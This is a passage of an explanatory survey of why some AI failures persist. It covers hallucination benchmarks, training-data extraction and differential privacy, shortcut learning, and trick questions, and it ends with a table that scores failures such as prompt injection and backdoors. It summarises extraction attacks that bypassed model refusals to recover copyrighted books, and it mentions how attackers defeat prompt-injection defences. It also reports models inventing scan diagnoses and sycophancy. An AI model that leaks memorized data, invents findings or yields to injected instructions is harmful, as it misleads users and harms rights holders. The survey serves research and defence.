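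*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so the usual scoring would discourage developers from adopting it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved the score at every penalty for errors they tried.

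The same experiment suggests that better scoring would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues report that, without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the question announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points. The models therefore kept guessing too often even after being told the penalty. Training under the new rules might change that, but the experiment did not test it. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, chooses its own training rewards and could penalise guesses without waiting for public benchmarks to change.

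### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which they must answer from memory. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

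According to Artificial Analysis, the top score had risen to 33 by early 2026 and to 44 after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. In October it reached 54 on a new version of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most models score lower on this version than on the previous one because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table breaks down some of these results, with shares calculated from the published figures and rounded.

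| Model and date of result | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions answered correctly. GPT-5.5's rate is 86%, but the model gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions. A low rate does not make a model useful. The lowest in the September ranking was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

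Not all developers have made this progress. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compared systems on a revised version of SimpleQA in November 2026. Most of the other open models and two of the three leading commercial ones guessed almost every time they lacked the right answer. The six Jais 3 models usually declined to answer, though this was their developers' own test.

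More capable models are not reliably better at declining questions they should not answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average accuracy, 81%, but declined only 46% of the questions it should have declined. An ordinary Llama model of the same size was 78% accurate and declined 66% of them. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons, was 80% accurate and declined 66%, so reasoning does not always make a model worse at declining.

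Search lets a model look up a fact that was missing from its training data or appeared there only once. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But if the search finds nothing, the model again has to guess or decline, and most tests still reward guessing. The model can also misreport what it finds, as the summarising programs did in 2020. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur, since software could compare each claim with the source. In practice these errors are hard to remove, and Chen and colleagues' agents closed less than half the gap to a perfect score on them. AA-Omniscience excludes search, so it cannot show how many of the remaining errors search would prevent.

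### The price in answered questions

Developers are mitigating hallucination but have not fixed it. The best models of late 2026 make far fewer false statements than those of a year earlier. Still, of the benchmark answers from Gemini 4 Carbon that were either right or wrong, about 7% were wrong, and these errors occurred without an attacker.

A model that declines more questions does not always give fewer acceptable answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama declined about 31% and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma declined about 3% and hallucinated on 59%. However, three stronger models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined between 49% and 56% of the questions, which the benchmark's developers consider a serious limit on their usefulness.

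A model can still make false statements when it declines to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist. In a manual review of 64 responses in which a model had correctly declined, 11 still contained false claims about related subjects.

Among the leading models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 now show the tradeoff between avoiding wrong answers and giving right ones. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 17 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 but also about 9 fewer right ones. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.1 is better for anyone who thinks the harm is smaller, and it scores about 9 points higher on a test that counts only right answers.

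## Memorized training data and the cost of preventing its extraction

A language model can memorize a passage from its training data so exactly that someone can recover it by querying the model, even if the passage contains a private address or comes from a copyrighted book. Developers have a mathematically proven remedy for part of this problem, but they rarely use it because it makes models much less accurate.

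### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage if its parameters encode the passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Extraction means recovering such a passage by querying the model. Some memorization is necessary, since a model has to spell words correctly. Memorization becomes a failure when the passage is private or belongs to someone else.

A match between a model's output and its training data is evidence of memorization only if it is too long to be a coincidence. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared recent news articles with older training data and found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. They doubled that length and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

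Researchers who have the training data can give a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and check whether it produces the next 50. Many models do this for roughly 1% of their training data. Attackers usually lack the data, so they have to find prompts that make the model emit memorized text and then recognize which outputs are memorized.

### From planted secrets to ChatGPT

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues measured memorization by planting secrets in training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. Given the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. In a similar test with a random nine-digit number, the model gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of the next most likely candidate out of a billion. Memorization began while the model was still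 improving on new text, so it was not caused by training for too long.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-2 had memorized text from individual documents. Many people had assumed that large models would not do this because they see most of their data only a few times. The researchers selected 1,800 suspicious outputs and confirmed with OpenAI that over 600 were verbatim copies of training data, including one person's name, address and phone number. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document, although a document can repeat the same string many times.

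Larger models memorize more. When Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of the open model RedPajama, memorized text made up 0.8% of the 3-billion-parameter version's output and 1.4% of the 7-billion-parameter version's. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, also cites earlier research that found models almost never memorize a sequence that occurs only once.

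ChatGPT had also memorized training data, though existing attacks made it appear to leak 50 times less than any earlier model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a repeated-word attack that made it emit training data 150 times as often, and they recovered more than 10,000 passages. Training the model as a chatbot had hidden the memorized text without removing it, and OpenAI's later patch did not remove it either.

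### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. A training procedure A, which includes random choices, has this property if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stronger. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails.

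With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Including a record can therefore make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely as it would have been without that record, apart from δ. Suppose someone's nine-digit account number appears in a single record. An attacker who queries a model trained without that record can only guess, with a chance of 1 in a billion. If the model was trained on the record with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the attacker's chance is at most

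7.4 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.11 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.5 in a billion.

The limit holds against every possible attack on the model, including attacks not yet invented, but it does not cover anything the model could have learned from other records. It also weakens quickly as ε grows, and the factor is already about 22,000 at ε = 10.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to achieve differential privacy changes how the training software uses gradients. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, so an unusual example with a very large gradient can have a strong effect. Private training prevents this in three steps:

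1. It computes the gradient of each example separately and shortens any that is longer than a limit C.
2. It adds the shortened gradients together, then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to the value for every parameter.
3. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the model.

In 2025, Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives σ as about 0.61 and the batch size as about 518,000 text sequences. Before the division, one sequence can move the parameters by at most C in any direction, and the noise in that direction is typically about 0.61C. The noise can therefore largely mask the effect of a single sequence, but not a pattern that thousands of sequences share.

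Each batch is a random sample, which strengthens the protection because an attacker doesn't know which updates used a given sequence. Based on the dataset's size, only about four of the 100,000 updates would have used each sequence.

The noise affects all one billion parameters, so its total length is about 0.61C × √10⁹ ≈ 19,000C. It would overwhelm the signal from a small batch, which is one reason private training needs so much computing power.

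### How accurate VaultGemma is

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
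| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training method, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that the model performs roughly as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. They called it the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google had, however, used the same data to train a non-private model 27 times its size.

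In the earlier experiment with planted secrets, differentially private training with ε = 1.21 raised the model's loss on new text from 1.17 to 1.59 and made training 10 to 100 times slower. A tiny amount of noise also stopped the extraction and raised the loss only to 1.26, but ε was then a billion, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee. Training with so little noise might fail against a better attack, as many untested defences for image classifiers did.

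### Text that appears more than once

For text in a single sequence, private training comes closest to a fix, because its privacy limit holds even against an attacker who knows the method. In Google's own test, Sinha and colleagues checked about a million training samples and detected no memorization in a privately trained model, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorized some text.

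The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text. VaultGemma's training could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. With seven copies, the factor of 7.4 applies seven times and becomes about 1.2 million. The proof then only limits the chance of recovering the account number to about 1 in 800. With ten copies, the limit is about 1 in 2.

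Diwan and colleagues tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. The comparison is rough because they could not confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and Gemma 2 2B is a larger model. The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which never covered repeated text, but it shows how much text the guarantee can leave unprotected.

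Protecting all of a user's data as a single unit could help. Sinha and McKenna consider this better when developers know which records belong to whom, but developers rarely know this for web text. A person's address may appear on ten pages under different spellings, and Rando and colleagues point out that data for language models has no clear boundaries between training examples.

### Why rare facts make privacy expensive

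In a 2020 paper, Vitaly Feldman argued that a model may need to memorize individual examples to be as accurate as possible. Many kinds of data have a long tail of cases that are individually rare but together make up a large share of the data.

Suppose a set of 100,000 labelled animal photographs includes 5,000 species that appear exactly twice. A photograph removed at random has a 10% chance of showing one of these species, which would then appear only once among the rest. About 10% of new photographs from the same source will therefore show a species that the model has seen only once. To label them correctly, the model has to memorize the label of that one example. There is no way to tell in advance which single examples will be useful and which are mistakes or oddities, so the model labels new photographs most accurately if it memorizes them all.

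If most of the data lies in a long tail of rare examples, any remedy that stops a model from depending on single examples, as differential privacy does, will make the model less accurate. Better methods may need less noise or computing, but they cannot recover information that the privacy guarantee requires the model to ignore.

Feldman's argument is about labels and does not require a model to reproduce whole paragraphs. A model might learn a rare fact without retaining its original wording, or look it up in a database. Neither helps when the fact itself is private, such as a phone number.

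In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of their claims the real Wikipedia articles supported. On scientific topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, which was not. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although its training ended before those articles existed.

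VaultGemma wrote false statements in place of facts it had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. That threshold cannot apply to all private training, because VaultGemma answered some trivia questions correctly after training at ε = 2 with far more data and much larger batches.

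### Deduplication and output filters

Because repetition encourages memorization, developers can remove duplicate text before training. This takes few resources, and Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel concluded in 2022 that it reduces privacy risks. But it doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorize text, because training can still repeat what remains. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, then trained the model on the remaining text about 12 times.

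Nasr and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models released in versions trained with and without deduplication, and found that deduplication did not make the training data harder to extract.

| Pythia model | Memorized share of output, ordinary data | Memorized share of output, deduplicated data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.453% | 0.578% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0.548% | 0.596% |

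Deduplication may still have protected particular passages, since these totals do not show which text each model memorized. Near-copies are also harder to remove than exact copies. For example, a famous sentence can remain in thousands of different articles that quote it.

An output filter compares a model's answer with protected text and blocks any match. The model keeps everything it has memorized, so the filter avoids the loss of accuracy that Feldman predicts. But the filter can only block text that the developer knows to protect, and it may miss a slightly altered copy. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, users can run the model without the filter.

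### Whole books

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, after giving it only a short passage from the beginning. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models with added safeguards. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order.

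| Model | Share of the book extracted | Had to bypass refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of their overall security. The researchers also mostly chose books that Llama had memorized well, and most of their attempts recovered no more than 10% of a copyrighted book. However, they extracted four books almost completely from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still under copyright.

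The researchers ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and notified the four companies. When the 90-day notice period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Developers have since released newer models, which these results do not cover.

### Memorization in court

US courts have so far focused mainly on training. In 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* found that training on books could be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

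Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies it had downloaded. According to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), a judge approved the deal in July 2026, but the settlement leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reports that the judge did not rule at a hearing on 21 October.

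GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that simple requests had made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that both these answers and the memorized lyrics in the model were unauthorised copies. The model stored the lyrics as probability values, but this made no difference to the ruling, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

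GEMA also won most of its claims against Suno, a music generator, over the melodies and other musical elements of six songs. The Munich court applied US law to the training done in the United States and rejected fair use. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, the judges distinguished the case from Bartz and Kadrey because Suno's users could obtain music substantially similar to the originals.

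If higher courts uphold this view, an output filter will not be enough in Germany, because the memorized copy inside the model will itself infringe copyright. Differential privacy for single sequences would not solve the problem either, since the lyrics of a well-known song appear many times in the training data.

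## Shortcut learning and failures under distribution shift

A model can learn a shortcut without memorizing any of its training data, for example by recognizing cows from the grass in their photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions, and suggests that many problems of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning.

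Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. These errors can occur on ordinary inputs, such as a photo of a cow on a beach, without an attacker. The non-robust features behind many adversarial examples are also predictive patterns, but someone has to search for the input change that exploits them.

### Why training prefers the background

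Take 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them the cow stands on grass or the camel on sand, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. The animal's shape always gives the right answer, but it is harder to extract from the pixels, so suppose its signal is only a tenth as strong. A simple model adds up the two signals:

score = w_b · b + w_s · 0.1 · s

Here b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, s is +1 for the shape of a cow and −1 for that of a camel, and a positive score means "cow". Both weights start at zero, so the model at first gives each animal a probability of one half. With the usual loss for two classes, the first training step then pushes the weights in proportion to

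background: 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, and shape: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The background weight therefore grows nine times as fast. The model can cut its average loss from 0.69 to 0.20 using the background alone, by assigning 95% probability to the animal that the background suggests.

Each photograph changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong animal. That probability is now 5% for the 950 typical photographs and 95% for the 50 exceptions, an average of 9.5%, down from 50% at the start. The changes that teach the model to use shape are therefore 81% smaller, although shape is the only feature that is always right.

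This small model would still learn shape with enough further training, because it has no other way to remove its remaining errors. A large network can instead memorize the 50 exceptions. It would then make no mistakes on the training set and score about 95% on new photographs from the same source, but it would mislabel nearly every new cow on a beach.

### Hospitals, textures and a second test set

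Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in medicine (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both, then tested them on new patients from the same source and on patients in Indiana. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would give 0.5.

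| Training data | New patients, same source | Patients in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looks far better than the others only because its score includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using anything in the lungs, already gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

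Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. A large imbalance improved results on new patients from those two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at home, so the study does not show that such networks always fail at other hospitals. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes all its results imprecise.

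In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested what neural networks use to recognise objects in photographs by making pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet did so only about 22% of the time. The same type of network chose the shape about 81% of the time after training on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label.

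In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it, although the models that did best on the old photographs also tended to do best on the new ones. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs had been selected, leaving only 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that even a slight shift does serious harm.

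### Remedies that depend on knowing the shortcut

Developers can add variety to training data by repainting the images or by collecting data from more places. Zech and colleagues' results show the risk in the second method, since adding a hospital also gave the network a new shortcut. Variety helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the label, for instance by giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia.

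Another remedy is to train the model to reduce its loss on the group where it does worst, instead of its average loss. The cow and camel photographs form four groups, one for each combination of animal and background. A model that relies on the background gets the two rare groups entirely wrong, so it has to use other features to reduce its loss on them. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 that this method fails with large networks that can memorize the exceptions, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. When the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data so closely, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points. But the method needs a label for each photograph's background, so someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

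Invariance methods try to find the stable features automatically. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one region and 80% of those from another. For a model that uses only the background, the best weight is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 in the first region and ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4 in the second. Shape has the same relation to the label in both regions, so its best weight stays the same. Training can penalise any feature whose best weight changes between regions.

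Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many such methods in 2020 on seven collections of images, each drawn from several settings, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one setting, tested on the one left out, and tuned every method with equal care. None beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Many earlier gains had apparently depended on weakly tuned baselines or inconsistent ways of choosing hyperparameters. Developers still had no general method for handling shortcuts they had not identified. The comparison does not refute Sagawa and colleagues, who measured accuracy on the worst-performing group under a known shortcut.

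### What scale and broader data changed

The largest improvement came from training on far more data. In 2021, OpenAI presented CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One version matched an older network's accuracy of about 76% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but recognised 60% of sketches of the same objects, compared with 25% for the older network. Very large vision models also came to rely more on shape. A model with 22 billion parameters that Google described in 2023 classified images by shape rather than texture in 87% of cases, much closer to the human rate of 96%.

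These results do not prove that scale alone removes shortcuts, because the larger models also had different designs and data. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images contains many sketches, so a test on sketches may no longer involve much of a shift. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in 2024 by training CLIP models on web photographs, leaving out drawings and other artistic renditions. They concluded that having such renditions in the training data explains a significant part of CLIP's success on those styles. Broad training then helps mainly by making more conditions familiar, so it gives less protection in conditions that few people photograph.

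### Pictures that contradict expectations

The general knowledge that newer models learn in training can itself act as a shortcut. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five leading models of the time identified well-known objects and counted their parts without error. On versions with one detail changed, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, their average accuracy was 17%. About three quarters of all answers matched what is usually true of the object. Erasing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the surroundings helped to trigger the familiar answer.

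Scores on this test have since risen sharply. AnotherWrapper, a site that compiles benchmark results, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first in October 2026 with 83.6%. But the images had been public for more than a year, so later models may have trained on them or on similar ones.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new pairs of ordinary and altered images, including brain scans in which the tumour region was replaced with the same region from another type of scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Neither was a leading model by then, and the questions mentioned the usual answer first, so this was a stress test. Enlarging the relevant part of the image helped both models, but it did little for several open models and sometimes made them worse.

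A model that gives the familiar answer for an altered picture may have failed to detect the change, or it may have detected it and still answered from its training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, distinguished between these possibilities by putting solved examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". With 16 examples, the largest version of the open model Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The two gains should have been similar if the examples had only taught the answer format, so the model must already have had much of the ability to detect the changes.

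The remedy helped smaller models less, and it lowered the largest model's accuracy at counting legs on ordinary animals by 6.3 points. The examples also included altered pictures, which gave the model evidence that a picture might not match what it had learned. A user with a single unusual photograph would rarely know to give such a warning.

### Puzzles with one changed detail

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 such riddles so that the obvious answer became correct, for example by having the cowboy leave on Monday. They gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

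| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models often invented a trick where none was needed. The better they could recite a riddle from memory, the more likely they were to solve the original and the less likely they were to solve the altered version. But none of them used extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other eight. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) had found the same weakness in eleven models, which solved logic puzzles almost perfectly until someone changed a detail.

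Ordinary questions can mislead a model in a similar way. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts how a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants in early 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) repeated the question with seven models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities they gave to "walk" and "drive". At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking however the question was phrased. Mentioning the car wash made walking less likely by roughly the same amount at every distance, so the models weighed the need for the car against the distance, even though the car has to be at the car wash however far away it is. However, these models had to answer immediately, without working through the problem first.

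*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but full of numbers that invite a calculation, such as a plan to fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the models stayed below 30%. Some models carried on even after identifying the problem, as GLM-5.1 did in 86.2% of such cases. The researchers kept questions that had made a strong model fail, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Models usually gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately, and a short addition to the prompt prevented many of the errors.

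The newest models tested do better, at least on familiar kinds of trick question. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of common sense on which nine people averaged 83.7%. The best model score was 41.7% when OpenAI's o1-preview was new, and SimpleBench later listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives 81.9% for Claude Fable, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* reports 86.6% for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The 86.6% score would be the first above the human average, though the average of nine people is a weak standard.

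A blogger's small test found a large difference between two models from one company. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) changed the familiar puzzle about a bat that costs a dollar more than a ball so that the bat costs exactly a dollar. Opus 4.8 gave the memorized answer, 5 cents, in all three runs, while Fable 5 gave the correct answer, 10 cents, each time. A model can also get a famous question right because it was trained on public discussion of it. The car-wash question, for example, drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, and later models may have been trained on many of them.

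### Diagnoses without a scan

The hospital network used the X-ray, if only to recognise where it came from, but some newer models will interpret a scan that nobody has supplied. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, but included no image. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each of five image types, including chest X-rays and brain scans. The Decoder reports that the invented diagnoses were heavily skewed towards severe illness. In a wider test of 200 questions without pictures, all the leading models described visual details in more than 60% of cases, and in 90 to 100% when the prompt included instructions typical of benchmark tests.

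The medical test is harder than an ordinary conversation because the model is falsely told that an image is included, but the same thing could happen in a hospital if a file failed to load. The result also weakens the evidence from medical benchmarks. If a model can produce a plausible diagnosis from the wording of a question alone, it may score well on real scans while making little use of them.

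### Which shortcuts have become rarer

Models now rely much less on texture and have much less trouble with sketches, because broad training data cover those cases. The best models also fall for fewer well-known trick questions. It is less clear how they handle new alterations, since none of the controlled studies of altered pictures and riddles included the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The remaining failures are often easier to mitigate than the old ones, because a hint in the prompt can bring out an ability the model already has.

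Shortcuts specific to one dataset persist because training still rewards any feature that predicts the label. A large model fine-tuned on X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates can lower its training loss by recognizing the hospital, as Zech and colleagues' networks could in 2018. Testing on new patients from those hospitals would not expose the problem, so a third hospital would have to test the model on its own patients. That can be hard when the disease is rare. Zech and colleagues' Indiana data had only 39 cases among 3,807 X-rays, so the estimate of the pooled network's AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.885.

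## Which properties predict that a failure will persist

Shortcut learning and prompt injection have both outlasted several generations of models, although only prompt injection involves an attacker. Stray foreign characters, in contrast, disappeared from Claude's answers in eight days. Six properties might explain why some failures last. Developers can test for each one when they discover a failure.

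### Six properties and their tests

A failure is more likely to persist if an adversary can adapt to the remedy. A remedy for an ordinary fault only has to work on ordinary inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs that the remedy doesn't cover. In an essay that Willison quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe how this happens with prompt injection. If developers mark outside text with delimiters, attackers put delimiters in their own text, and if developers rank instructions, attackers claim a higher rank. A failure has this property if someone would gain from causing it and could keep trying after the repair.

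A failure may persist because its cause is spread through what the model learned. Engineers can replace a tokenizer, but no separate part of a network makes it guess people's birthdays. A cause counts as spread out if engineers could not remove the failure by replacing one component or restoring an earlier version.

A failure can also depend on the same ability that makes the system useful. An assistant that ignored every instruction in outside text could not follow the installation steps on a web page when its user wanted it to. Similarly, Schneier and Raghavan point out that clearing an agent's memory removes a stored injection but also the context that the agent needs. To test for this property, developers can ask what else the system would lose if they blocked the behaviour completely.

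A failure is hard to detect when no program can mark the system's response to a new input as right or wrong without human help. It is also hard to train away, because training needs a score. Machine unlearning, the removal of particular training data's influence from a model, became harder for this reason. According to Rando and colleagues, exact methods exist for simple classifiers trained on clearly separate examples. With language models, developers want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping related knowledge of biology, and they have no exact definition of success.

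A failure may persist because developers can neither list its possible triggers nor cover nearly all of them. Rumbelow and Watkins could run all 50,257 tokens of a vocabulary through a model to look for glitch tokens, but nobody can do the same for altered images. Even if an attacker may change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8 steps, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 possible levels, which gives as many as 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of one picture.

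Fixing the failure may reduce accuracy, remove useful features or cost the developer money. These drawbacks matter most when the failure harms users or outsiders, because the developer then bears the drawbacks while others get the benefit. Developers can estimate the drawbacks of the best remedy they know and ask whether competitors would also face them.

### How the failures score

The table shows how the persistent classes and the quickly fixed failures score on the six tests. The scores are judgments, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

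| Failure | Adversary adapts | Cause is spread | Same ability | No automatic check | Too many triggers | Costly remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistent** | | | | | | |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Extraction of memorized data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
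| Hallucination | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut learning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sycophancy in general | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **Fixed quickly** | | | | | | |
| Flattery from the GPT-4o update | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude's dropped tokens | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
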